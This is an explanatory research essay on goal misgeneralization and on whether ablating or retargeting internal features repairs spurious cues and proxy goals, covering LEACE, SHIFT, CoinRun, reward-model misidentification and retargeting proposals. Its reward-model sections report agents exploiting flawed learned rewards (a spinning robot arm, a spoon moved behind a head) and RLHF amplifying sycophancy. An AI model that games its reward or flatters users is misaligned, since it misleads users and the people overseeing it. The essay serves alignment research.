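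Last-layer retraining also depends on balanced pictures. Some earlier studies had reported gains from retraining on data as unbalanced as the original training set, which would have made the method an easy fix for any classifier. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the share of exceptions, the pictures that break the correlation, in both the training and retraining sets. They found that retraining helped significantly only when the second set was better balanced than the first. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the exceptions, and the CoinRun training levels contain none.

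A classifier can score much better on the worst group and still be influenced by the cue. One that calculates 3 × shape + background labels all four kinds of picture correctly, but the result of its calculation still changes with the background. Wang and Lu measured how far a network's predictions are from those it gives without the cue, with 0 meaning no difference. On Waterbirds, the figure was 0.89 for ordinary networks and still 0.61 after last-layer retraining.

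### Erasing a concept from the activations

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) edits the activations instead. It guarantees that, on the data used to fit it, no linear classifier can predict the erased concept from the edited activations better than a constant guess. Belrose and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when the average activations are the same for every value of the concept. One direction is easy to see, because a linear score w·h + b has the average w·(average of h) + b, so groups with equal average activations get equal average scores.

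Many edits would meet this condition, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, in mean squared distance. It subtracts the overall average, rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, and removes their components along the directions that correlate with the concept. Then it reverses the rescaling.

In a test of LEACE on short biographies, a classifier predicted each person's profession from the activations of the language model BERT. Erasing gender from the activations lowered accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their true profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But refitting the classifier to the erased activations raised accuracy to 78.1% and the gap to 0.158, which undid about two-thirds of the reduction in the gap.

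This is possible even though no linear classifier can detect gender any more, because that guarantee covers all the biographies taken together, while the gap compares women and men within the same profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that erasing a concept across the whole dataset differs from erasing it within each label whenever the concept and the label are correlated.

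The scoring example shows why. Suppose the two kinds of bird are equally common and 95% of each appear on their usual background. Then even a perfect bird detector carries information about the background: shape averages 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 over the pictures with water and −0.9 over those with land. LEACE has to cancel this difference. Applied to activations that consist of the two numbers (shape, background), its formula gives

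(shape − 0.9 × background, 0).

The first number now averages 0 on both backgrounds, as guaranteed. But it is 0.1 for a waterbird on water and 1.9 for a waterbird on land, so anyone who knows the bird is a waterbird can still tell the background from it. For landbirds, the values are −0.1 on land and −1.9 on water. The most common pictures of the two birds are now only 0.2 apart, so a little noise would be enough to confuse them.

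He and colleagues prove in general that if the concept and the label are correlated, no edit can equalise the averages both overall and within each class unless it also destroys all linear information about the label. Concerned with privacy, they tested LEACE on activations that hospitals might share. After they erased the presence of a chest tube from the activations for chest X-rays, a classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, and the erasure made the diagnosis harder to predict. A variant that equalises the averages within each diagnosis recovered most of that loss, but it needs labels for both the tube and the diagnosis.

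The guarantee also covers only linear classifiers, and the remaining layers of a network are not linear, so they may recover the concept. Belrose and colleagues therefore also erase a concept at every layer. Because each edit changes what the later layers receive, they fit and apply the edit at one layer before fitting the edit for the next. When they erased part-of-speech information (noun, verb and so on) from the 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing random directions left it at 0.69.

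### Ablating features that a person judges irrelevant

LEACE needs examples labelled with the concept, and last-layer retraining needs examples that break the correlation. SHIFT, a method that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, needs neither. They trained a classifier on activations from Pythia-70M, a small language model, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender and profession were perfectly correlated in the training data, just as the coin and the end of the level were in CoinRun.

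SHIFT first uses sparse autoencoders to find the features that most affect the classifier's output. In this case there were 67. A person then looks at the texts that activate each feature and judges whether the feature is relevant to the task. Marks and colleagues judged 55 irrelevant, for example because they promoted words associated with women, and set them to zero. As an optional last step, they trained the edited classifier further on the same ambiguous biographies. They then tested it on biographies of equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

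| Classifier | Correct profession | Output matches gender | Correct in worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Ablated, then trained further | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons ablated instead | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Random guesses would match gender 50% of the time, so the ablation removed nearly all of the classifier's reliance on gender. Unlike in the BERT experiment, further training did not bring that reliance back. Gender still predicted the label perfectly in the training biographies, so the classifier would probably have gone back to using gender if the ablation had left it easy to detect. Removing individual neurons worked poorly compared with removing the autoencoder's features, even though the researchers had chosen the neurons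 using the balanced biographies.

The result depends on the autoencoder having found separate features for gender and profession. Researchers now use a version of this task to compare autoencoders. *Aligned Training* (2026) explains that a high score means an autoencoder has put the spurious attribute into separate features, which can be removed without damaging the intended concept. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) found much the same when explanations were used to guide an image classifier's training. The classifier's reliance on a shortcut was easiest to reduce when the shortcut could be isolated from the object.

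An autoencoder's features also depend partly on chance. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same layer of an image network from different random starting points and matched their features by direction. Removing a feature had nearly the same effect on the network's output as removing its match for only 12% to 70% of matched features, depending on the network layer and the size of the autoencoder. Two features may point in the same direction but respond to different parts of an image. A label such as "background feature" therefore isn't enough to predict how removing the feature will change the output, so one has to measure the change.

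### A driver that brakes when the brake light is on

An agent can rely on a spurious cue without having a proxy goal. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive by predicting a human driver's actions from camera images. The images include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so the network learns to brake only when the light is on. This fails on the road because the light stays off until the network itself brakes.

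The network uses the light as a cue and does not brake in order to turn it on, even though the driver's actions do affect the light on the road. Training rewarded only agreement with the recorded actions, and the network's output has no effect on the next image in a recording.

In this illustration, a second network trained with the dashboard masked drives well because it has to learn from the pedestrian in the road instead. If the first network brakes only when it sees the light, masking the light after training would stop it from braking. Ablation repairs the bird classifier because shape already has some weight in the score, whereas a network that has learned only the light has no other cue for braking.

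The brake light is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues produced the same failure in games by adding the imitator's previous action to its input, for example as a small symbol on the screen. In the Atari game Pong, a network given the symbol predicted the expert's recorded moves better than a network without it, but scored lower when it played. They also cite results from a driving simulator, where a network given the car's past positions predicted held-out recordings better than one without them but drove worse, averaging 6.49 collisions against 3.38.

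To fix this, they trained one network to cope with every possible mask. During training, they set a random selection of the input variables to 0 and told the network which ones. Afterwards they let it play with different masks and kept the one that earned the most reward. In the Atari games Pong and UpNDown, this raised the reward to the level of a network that had never seen the symbol. The chosen mask works even though it is applied after training, because the network has already learned to act without the masked variables.

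This works only when the variables are separate. In MountainCar, a simple game about driving up a hill, the method earned a reward of −137 with separate variables and −145 when each input number mixed several variables (higher is better). When the researchers chose the mask by asking an expert, the rewards were −140 and −165, respectively. *GABRIL* (2025) instead steers the network's attention during training, using records of where human experts looked.

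In robots, a spurious cue can select a whole task. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) studies robots that receive a spoken or written instruction and a camera image, where an irrelevant part of the scene appeared with one task in training. The test pairs the instruction for one task with the scene from another and counts how often the robot attempts the task that matches the scene. If the scene only selects the task, removing the cue could change what the robot pursues but leave it able to pursue either task, although a robot that skilfully carries out the wrong task looks much like an agent with a proxy goal.

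### What ablation assumes

Ablation repaired these classifiers, where it did, under the following conditions.

1. The experimenter has identified the right feature, and the edit reaches every copy of it that affects the output.
2. The feature is separable from the intended one, so that removing it does little damage to anything else.
3. The value put in its place is neutral, as 0 is in the scoring example.
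4. The network has learned the intended feature, and that feature already has enough weight to settle the output once the cue is gone.
5. Nothing after the edit recovers the cue, either through further training or through later layers that compute it again from what remains.
6. The output does not change later inputs. A label leaves the picture as it was, whereas a driver's braking turns on the light that it sees next.
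7. The fault lies only in the output's dependence on the cue, so that no wrong target remains once the dependence is gone.

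## Where an agent can hold a goal, and what ablation does in each place

Imagine a mouse in a maze where reaching either the corner or a piece of cheese ends the episode. The corner is worth 10 to the mouse and is 5 steps away. The cheese is worth 6 and is 2 steps away. Each step costs 1, so the corner yields 10 − 5 = 5 and the cheese yields 6 − 2 = 4. The mouse therefore goes to the corner.

A planner could get this answer by combining an estimate of the current situation (where the corner, the cheese and the walls are), a model of what actions do (which squares a series of moves leads to) and a specification of the target (the 10 and the 6). Other agents store only a result. A value function may hold just the totals, 5 for setting off towards the corner and 4 for the cheese, and a trained response may hold just the move. An ablation can affect any of these five places, and edits in different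 places can change the mouse's path in the same way.

### One mouse, five places to edit

Setting the corner's worth to 0 makes the trip there yield −5. The trip to the cheese still yields 4, so the mouse goes there. This resembles the repair of the bird classifier, where shape already had enough weight to determine the label once the background was removed. If the cheese's worth is also set to 0, the trip to the cheese yields −2. Both trips are now worse than staying put, which yields 0, so the mouse stands still, although it still knows where everything is and how to get there. An agent trained only with the cheese in the corner might never have learned to value the cheese separately, in which case setting only the corner's worth to 0 would leave it standing still.

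Hiding the corner from view edits the mouse's estimate of the situation. It changes nothing if the weights already store the corner's location, as they might after training in mazes where the corner was always at the top right. Hiding the cheese also changes nothing when the mouse was already going to the corner. In a maze where the corner is 8 steps away, however, the corner yields only 2 and the mouse would normally choose the cheese, so hiding the cheese sends it to the corner. The average effect of a cheese ablation therefore depends on how many of the test mazes are ones where the mouse would otherwise choose the cheese.

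If the mouse can locate the corner only by sight, it may search for the corner once it is hidden. If the search adds two steps, the corner yields 3 and the mouse takes the cheese, just as it did when the corner was worth nothing. An experimenter could distinguish hiding the corner from making it worthless by removing the cheese. A mouse that still values the hidden corner would accept up to four extra steps to find it (10 − 9 = 1), while a mouse to which the corner is worthless would stay put. A capable agent might also infer the corner's location from other evidence, such as the outer walls that meet there, in which case hiding the corner itself would have no effect.

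Damage to the agent's model of what actions do can also look like a change of target, even though the corner is still worth 10 to the mouse. If an ablation makes the mouse overestimate the route to the corner by two steps, the corner again seems to yield 3 and the mouse goes to the cheese. If it removes the information that walls block movement, the mouse may plan a straight line to the corner and push against a wall, which looks more like a loss of skill.

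A value function is harder to edit because it stores only the total expected reward. If the experimenter stops rewarding the corner, the stored total stays at 5 until the agent experiences the change. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, a neuroscience paper, describes this as the standard account of inflexible habits, in which stored values take little computation to use but do not update when a distant reward changes.

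Between the planner and the stored totals lies the *successor representation*, which stores how often the agent can expect to visit each state and keeps the rewards in a separate list. *Reward Bases* derives it by regrouping the sum of future rewards into

V = M r,

where r lists the reward of each state and M holds the expected visits, with later visits counting for less. Ignoring that discount, the mouse's M predicts one visit to the corner and 5 steps if it sets off towards the corner, and one visit to the cheese and 2 steps if it sets off towards the cheese. Multiplying by the rewards (10, 6 and −1 per step) gives 5 and 4. Replacing the 10 with 0 immediately gives −5 and 4, with no new experience, so zeroing the target works here as it does in the planner. A new wall across the route is a different matter, since M still contains the old route.

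*Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* turns this into a test for human learners. When an outcome loses its value, a person who plans should change behaviour at once. Someone who uses a successor representation should change at once for well-practised sequences of actions, but not for sequences that have recently changed. Someone who relies on stored values should change only after experiencing the devalued outcome.

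A trained response contains no target values, such as 10 and 5, that ablation could set to 0. Suppose the rule is "go up or right wherever the walls allow". If we remove a feature the rule depends on, such as an opening on the right, the network may make a different move, which could happen to lead to the cheese, or it may not move at all. A mouse that stands still after an ablation may therefore have lost its target or only the trigger for its usual move.

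### Three designs

An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value is the most like the bird classifier. A network scores each action, so any edit that lowers the score of 5 to below 4 redirects the mouse at its next move. Unlike in the classifier, the score already combines the corner's worth with its distance, and one feature may represent both.

A planner that scores predicted end states adds up each state's score when it needs it, so a single edit to the value it gives the corner applies in every maze, including new ones, as long as the rest of the planner works there.

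In an actor-critic agent, a finished actor chooses its moves without the critic, so editing the critic can matter only through further training. A common way to train the actor is to compare what a move led to with what the critic expected:

advantage = reward for the step + value of the next square − value of the present square.

Training makes moves with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the actor normally goes to the corner, so the critic values the starting square at 5. Occasionally the actor tries a step towards the cheese, which has a reward of −1 and leads to a square worth 5 if the actor continues to the cheese. The advantage is −1 + 5 − 5 = −1, so training discourages the step. Now suppose somebody edits the critic so that it gives the corner no value. The starting square, from which the actor usually goes to the corner, is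 now worth −5, and the same step has an advantage of −1 + 5 + 5 = 9. Training would now encourage the actor to go towards the cheese, as long as it sometimes tries that step. But if the environment still gives a reward of 10 at the corner, the critic will relearn its old estimate unless the experimenter keeps the edit in place.

| Design | What settles the choice | Edit that redirects the mouse | Edit that leaves it going to the corner |
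|---|---|---|---|
| Planner that scores end states | Worth of each end state minus the cost of the predicted steps | Set the corner's worth to 0 | Hide the corner, if the weights store its location |
| Agent that picks the highest-valued action | Stored totals of 5 and 4 | Lower the 5 below 4 | Stop the reward at the corner, without further experience |
| Actor trained with a critic | The actor's probability for each move | Edit the actor, or edit the critic and train further | Edit the critic and freeze the actor |

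The last row applies to layers that only the critic uses. If the actor and critic share image-processing layers, editing those layers affects both. The critic may also be a poor guide to what the actor pursues, since Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different proxies in CoinRun.

An experiment by Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, shows how strongly an edit on the critic's side can change behaviour while training continues. Their agent receives no reward from its environment, only a goal state g to reach. The critic represents states as vectors ψ(s) and actions taken in a state as vectors φ(s, a), and it scores an action by the product φ(s, a)·ψ(g). When there is a fixed list of actions, the agent chooses each with a probability proportional to

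exp(φ(s, a)·ψ(g) / τ),

where a smaller τ makes it stick more closely to the best action. Bastankhah and colleagues prove, under an assumption about how well the critic has learned, that this amounts to maximising an internal reward, which is the similarity between the states the agent visits and the goal.

They tested this in a maze of four rooms. When they gave a patch of floor the goal's vector, the agent visited that patch's room much more often, and it often detoured through the patch even in runs where it reached the real goal. When they gave every state in one room the negative of the goal's vector, the agent avoided that room in both training and testing and found other ways to the goal.

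Detours like these suggest that an agent is pursuing something. But Bastankhah and colleagues describe the similarity as encoding the agent's beliefs about where the goal is. On that reading, the edit gave the agent a false location for its old target rather than a new target. In this design, the same similarity represents both what the agent pursues and where it believes the goal is, so the experiment cannot separate the two. In these mazes, where movement is continuous, the method also trains a separate actor to follow the critic, so the edits presumably changed the agent's behaviour through training. The results do not show that the same edit would redirect an actor that had already been trained.

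### How a cue becomes a target

A classifier that relies on a spurious cue makes mistakes. An agent that learns to maximise the classifier's output can also produce more of the cue, which the classifier cannot do itself.

Engineers often cannot write down a reward for the behaviour they want, so they train a *reward model*, a network that scores behaviour, on comparisons in which somebody has marked the better of two recordings. The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers recording B to recording A is

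exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))),

where r adds up the network's reward over all the steps of a recording. Up to this point the reward model is an ordinary classifier, and its output changes neither recording. Then an agent trains to maximise r, and the agent's actions do change what the network scores.

Suppose a reward model for a robot arm has learned

r = closeness to the target + 0.1 × speed,

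because the arm happened to move slightly faster in the better recordings. If speeds in the recordings range from 0 to 5, speed adds at most 0.5 and rarely decides a comparison. But an arm that can spin at a speed of 200 gains 20 by spinning. The diagram for this agent has a path from the decision through speed to utility, so speed now has an instrumental control incentive, whereas for the reward model alone it was only a cue.

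Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, produced this failure in three simulated robot tasks: moving an arm's tip to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They made recordings of good and bad behaviour by adding different amounts of noise to an expert's actions. They used the true reward to label the better recording in each pair, so the comparisons contained no human error. They trained each reward model on 52,326 pairs. They then trained one agent on the learned reward and another on the true reward, for a million steps each, and averaged the results over three runs.

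| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The agents had learned to score highly under the reward model they were trained on. In the reaching task, the reward model gave its own agent 45.0 and the successful agent 3.4, and it also scored its own agent higher in the other two tasks. The reaching arm learned to fold up and spin very fast because speed was slightly correlated with reward in the recordings. Such speeds were also far outside the reward model's training data. The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head and even behind it. In most recordings the spoon approached from the front, so the reward model had learned to reward a low signed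 difference between spoon and mouth, which can go below zero, instead of a short distance.

Deleting a feature can remove only one of these two errors. When Tien and colleagues retrained the reward models without inputs irrelevant to the true reward, such as joint angles and speeds, the reaching agent improved drastically. Its performance fell almost linearly as they put more of those inputs back. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help the feeding robot, because its reward model was misusing the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, which a reward for feeding has to depend on. Removal was not enough for the scratching robot either, but its performance rose sharply when the researchers added an input indicating whether it had just scratched the itch.

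Accuracy on held-out comparisons did not reveal the problem, since some reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5%. Penalising the agent for straying from the recorded behaviour did not work in the test, because the agent exploited the penalty too and did even worse.

In this kind of failure, deleting speed from the reward model before the agent trains removes the incentive to spin, but deleting the speed feature from the trained agent may only leave it unable to sense how fast it is spinning.

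*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls the reward model's mistake "reward confusion" and relates it to goal misgeneralization. The two differ because the reward in CoinRun was correct, so there was no faulty reward model to repair. But an agent that receives the correct reward can still learn a value function that makes a similar mistake. If the cheese was always in the corner during training, a value function that depends only on the distance to the corner predicts the training reward perfectly. An agent that picks the highest-valued action will go to the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere.

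Reward models also shape language models. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens when a reward model slightly favours answers that agree with the user. In the idealised case they analyse, training on a reward r changes the probability of each answer y from its old value to

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β r(y)),

where β measures how hard the training pushes. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and agreement always earns 1 more than correction. With β = 1, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of e, from 0.25 to 0.68, which makes the probability 40%. With β = 3, it is 83%. A model that never agreed with false beliefs in the first place would not change, because there would be nothing to amplify.

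With weak training, the direction of the change depends only on whether agreeing answers get more reward on average. Strong training gives more influence to rare answers with very high rewards, which can reverse the direction. Shapira and colleagues found in their experiments that such reward gaps were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they considered. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its original level. The analysis shows that training selects for agreement, but the finished model need not represent agreement as an outcome to bring about. It may only have become more likely to write agreeable sentences.

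*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also makes the repair in the reward model, introducing one intended to ignore features such as answer length. On mathematical reasoning, the average reward hardly varied between short and long answers (standard deviation 0.03).

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the cause was a reward signal used to train a "Nerdy" personality. The signal was meant to pick out good answers but accidentally favoured creature metaphors. That personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. A feedback loop in training then spread the habit to other modes, so the reward's effects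 were no longer confined to that personality. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026 and removed the faulty signal.

### Replacing a target instead of deleting it

Zeroing both worths left the mouse standing still, so it didn't fetch the cheese. The alternative is to replace the old target with a new one. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed this for advanced AI under the name "Just Retarget the Search". The proposal is to find the system's internal concept of what its designers want and its internal search process, then rewire the search to aim at that concept. For the mouse, this would mean finding where the planner stores "corner" as its target and writing "cheese" there.

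The proposal assumes that the system has a usable internal concept of the intended target, such as human values or what the user intends, and that training produces a general-purpose search that can work towards any target it receives. If both assumptions hold, the target is stored separately from the skills that serve it, so one can change the target and keep the skills. Wentworth says that either assumption could fail, and that somebody still has to choose the right target. He does not consider the method robust enough for a superintelligent system, because a slightly wrong choice there could be disastrous.

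Rohin Shah raised the main objection in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. A system with limited computing power cannot examine every possible plan, so most of its work is deciding which plans to consider, and the shortcuts it uses to decide may suit only the old target. Suppose the mouse's planner considers ten routes, all leading towards the corner, and picks the best. Writing "cheese" into the scoring step would not help, because none of the ten routes reaches the cheese.

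Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines a search with rules of thumb for judging whether a move is likely to win. If someone changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible, the search would still run, but the rules of thumb and the stored endgame results would be useless.

Wentworth replied that a system can generate shortcuts for whatever target it has. A maze planner can ignore the walls and use straight-line distance as a rough guide, whatever the start and destination. He also pointed to a colleague whose job had ranged from building a prototype office to shipping books abroad by Christmas, which suggests that people have a search that accepts new targets. A search may also call itself to solve smaller problems, and Wentworth would retarget only the outermost call. Shah accepted that a learned program could have this architecture, but still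 expected real systems to be tuned more closely to their training tasks and to rely little on search.

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) tested the idea in a small agent, and the results were closer to what Shah expected. The agent, a network of about 5 million parameters, had learned to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, over a billion training steps. Simple linear classifiers trained on its activations accurately predicted what it would gather, craft or achieve next. Classifiers that read only the game's own description of the situation were also accurate, so the activations gave no sign of a separately stored goal. Steering the agent with the directions found by the activation classifiers did not make it pursue other goals.

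Changing the weights worked better. The author trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps, each on a single reward, such as killing cows or placing stone on water, and then copied the weights that had changed most back into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original to perform the new task as well as the retrained copy. Copying the weights for two tasks at once mostly produced an agent that pursued both.

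One can locate something connected with each goal, but it does not look like a slot that could hold any target. The author interprets the weights as sets of reflexes tied to particular goals and strengthened by the extra training. Each new goal also needed its own retraining before there was anything to copy, which is much more work than rewriting one entry.

*Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* (2024) reports a more hopeful sign from an even smaller network. The author rewarded an agent alternately for picking up purple keys and blue keys, starting with purple and switching after every 15 rounds of collecting experience. At first the agent needed more than 15 rounds to learn either task, but later it relearned each within 15 rounds and reached average rewards of 0.9 to 0.95 out of 1. Some structure evidently persisted across the switches, and the author suspects it was a separate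 representation of the goal. But shared skills for moving and avoiding obstacles would also speed up relearning, and the post does not locate or edit the goal.

### Planners that reject their own targets

Some planners do have an explicit place for targets, which they fill themselves using a *generator*, a network that proposes states to aim for. They then plan a route through one or more of these states. Here "target" mostly means a subgoal on the way to something that earns a reward. The generator can propose subgoals that the agent can't reach. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain et al., 2024) studied this in a small grid game where an agent has to collect a sword and a shield, avoid lava and then defeat a monster. In one planner, Skipper, about 3% of the proposed states were impossible in the game, such as a picture without an agent in it. Another 5%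 or so were possible but out of reach. For example, an agent that has picked up the sword cannot drop it, so it can never return to a state without the sword.

A few false proposals can cause large errors because the planner looks for the best route, and a route through an impossible state may look very good. Suppose the mouse's corner is worth 10 and is 7 steps away, but the generator proposes a square inside a wall that seems to shorten the trip to 5 steps. Net of steps, the corner appears to yield 5 when it really yields 3, so the mouse heads there when the cheese was the better choice. Rejecting the false square sends the mouse to the cheese without changing the corner's value of 10.

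Zhao and colleagues added an evaluator that estimates how many steps the agent needs to reach a proposed state. It learns from the rule

steps from here = 1 + steps from the next state,

with 0 on arrival and infinity if the episode ends without arrival. For a state that the agent can never reach, the estimate keeps growing, and the planner can reject the proposal. This works only if the evaluator has practised on such states. Ordinary training uses states that the agent did reach, so it gives the evaluator no examples of impossible ones. The researchers therefore drew half of the practice targets from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes and a quarter from the generator's own proposals.

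With the evaluator, Skipper followed fewer plans through unreachable states and did better on new tasks. The same was true of LEAP, a planner that builds whole chains of subgoals, so one unreachable subgoal can spoil the plan. The researchers didn't change what either agent was rewarded for. The agents behaved differently because their planners estimated more accurately which states they could reach.

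They also tested the evaluator on Dyna. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes *decision-time planning*, which helps choose the next action, from *background planning*, which does not immediately improve the next decision. Dyna uses background planning: it imagines the result of an action and uses it to update a stored value. Rejecting impossible results made these values more accurate and improved Dyna's performance considerably. But an edit to Dyna's generator changes its behaviour only through later updates to the stored values, whereas rejecting a subgoal in Skipper or LEAP can change the next move.

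## CoinRun experiments: what the agent sees, what it values and where it goes

Editing a CoinRun agent might change what it detects, how much reward its critic expects, or where its actor sends it. Researchers studied all three between 2020 and 2023, but on several different networks. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that connects them by removing the internal feature for the coin or the end wall from an agent that runs past the coin, then observing where the agent goes.

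### Blinding an agent to its hazards

In 2020, Jacob Hilton and four colleagues analysed an agent they had trained on the original CoinRun for about 2 billion time steps. Its network begins with five convolutional layers, which apply the same small grid of weights (a *kernel*) at every position in the image. In the third layer, they found directions that respond to recognisable objects, including coins, buzzsaws, enemies moving left and long walls. The other layers were much harder to interpret.

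They found these directions through *attribution*, which divides one of the network's outputs among its activations. Here the output was the value estimate. The method gradually raises all of the layer's activations from zero to their actual level, and credits each one with

activation × average slope of the value estimate along the way.

The credits add up to the difference between the actual estimate and the estimate with every activation set to zero. Hilton and colleagues computed the credits for a few thousand images and compressed them into a handful of directions, each a list of 32 numbers, one per channel. Most directions consisted almost entirely of a single channel.

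To blind the agent to buzzsaws, they projected out the buzzsaw direction v by changing the weights, so they didn't have to intervene while the agent played. If P is the projection and W the kernel of the next layer, then W(Ph) = (WP)h for any activations h, so replacing W with WP has the same effect as removing v at every position in every image. Since v was nearly a single channel, this came close to deleting the weights applied to that channel.

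They tested each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what killed it.

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original agent, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

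Editing the agent to blind it to buzzsaws raised the number of levels it failed because of them from 37 to 1,276 but did not measurably harm its other abilities. Blinding it to enemies moving left also increased deaths from enemies moving right, which is unsurprising because enemies turn round.

The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. When the researchers left the network unedited and made the buzzsaws invisible in the game, the agent lost 3,220 levels to them. The edit therefore produced about 39% of the increase in losses that real invisibility did. Repeating the procedure raised this to around 50%, but the researchers could not go further without damaging other abilities. The network evidently had other ways of detecting buzzsaws, much as the classifier held a second copy of the background.

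This experiment removed the agent's ability to see buzzsaws, and with it the ability to dodge them, but did not test the agent's goal. An agent pursuing the coin and an agent pursuing only the end of the level both have to dodge buzzsaws. With the coin in its usual place at the end, both would die more often after the edit, and in the same places.

### The same agent and a moved coin

Hilton and colleagues' attribution maps showed the coin contributing positively to the value estimate. A year later, jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, ran the published network on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent ignored the coin unless it happened to run into it, and carried on to the right-hand end. The positive attribution was therefore not good evidence that the agent was pursuing the coin. The agent already ran past the coin before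 the edit in the earlier experiment that made it blind to buzzsaws.

A feature that raises the value estimate is not necessarily what the agent is pursuing. In CoinRun, the estimate is a forecast of the chance of finishing the level, discounted for delay. In every training level, seeing the coin meant that the finish was close, so a coin on the screen would improve the forecast whatever the actor was pursuing. The actor also does not use this forecast to choose its moves. Hilton and colleagues once saw the estimate jump from 95% to 98% for a single step, when the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape beside a wall for a coin, but this had no effect on the agent's behaviour.

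The division of credit can also be arbitrary. Hilton and colleagues give the example of a value estimate that should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The coin and a long wall both appear there, so a network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The two networks would make the same forecast in every training level. But if somebody moved the coin to the middle of a level, the coin would add 1 point in the first network and 3 in the second, and the wall on its own would add 1 point in the first and subtract 1 in the second. Attribution on ordinary levels might show a large credit for the coin in one network and a small one in the other, although training gave neither any reason to prefer the coin to the wall.

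jbkjr and Langosco then repeated the attribution on levels with moved coins. The coin generally no longer received positive credit. On ordinary levels, one direction had clearly detected coins. On the altered levels, several directions responded to coins, and some of them also responded to buzzsaws or coloured ground. The way the network detects coins seemed to depend on the surroundings, but they called these results "somewhat inconclusive".

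Jacob Hilton commented below the post. He had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level, but he had reservations about the attribution results:

- The network had learned on the original game, but the levels with moved coins came from the Procgen version, which lacks the speed display. The network was therefore facing two changes at once.
- The analysis used the altered levels both to choose the most important directions and to measure their credit. A coin direction with a small remaining credit might have dropped out at the first step. One could instead choose the directions on ordinary levels and measure their credit on the altered ones.
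- The coin could lose credit because the lower layers respond to it less, or because the upper layers make less use of the response. Hilton expected a mixture of both.
- The pictures used to label a direction are the ones that activate it most. Coins may fill these pictures even if the direction gives coins only a small weight.

What ablation removes depends on which of the two possible causes explains the lost credit. Suppose the coin adds 0.1 to the value estimate, from an activation of 1 times a weight of 0.1. If moving the coin away from the wall lowers the activation to 0.2, the contribution falls to 0.02, and ablating the feature can remove only that 0.02. The network has then largely stopped detecting the coin in the very levels that could test its goal. If the activation stays at 1 but the upper layers don't use it, the coin is still fully represented, and ablation would remove much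 information but change little.

Hilton also pointed out that the trained weights were available for both versions of the game, in case anybody wanted to run an ablation.

### A critic drawn to the wall and an actor that runs through it

Langosco and colleagues avoided some of these difficulties by reading the critic's output directly. They used their own agent, trained on the Procgen version, so the test did not mix two versions of the game or depend on a choice of directions. They compared the critic's average value estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

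They also mapped which pixels most strongly influenced the estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. They drew only a weak conclusion from these maps because the direction of a pixel's influence was hard to interpret. Even buzzsaws sometimes seemed to raise the estimate. They also acknowledged that the coin might still matter somewhat.

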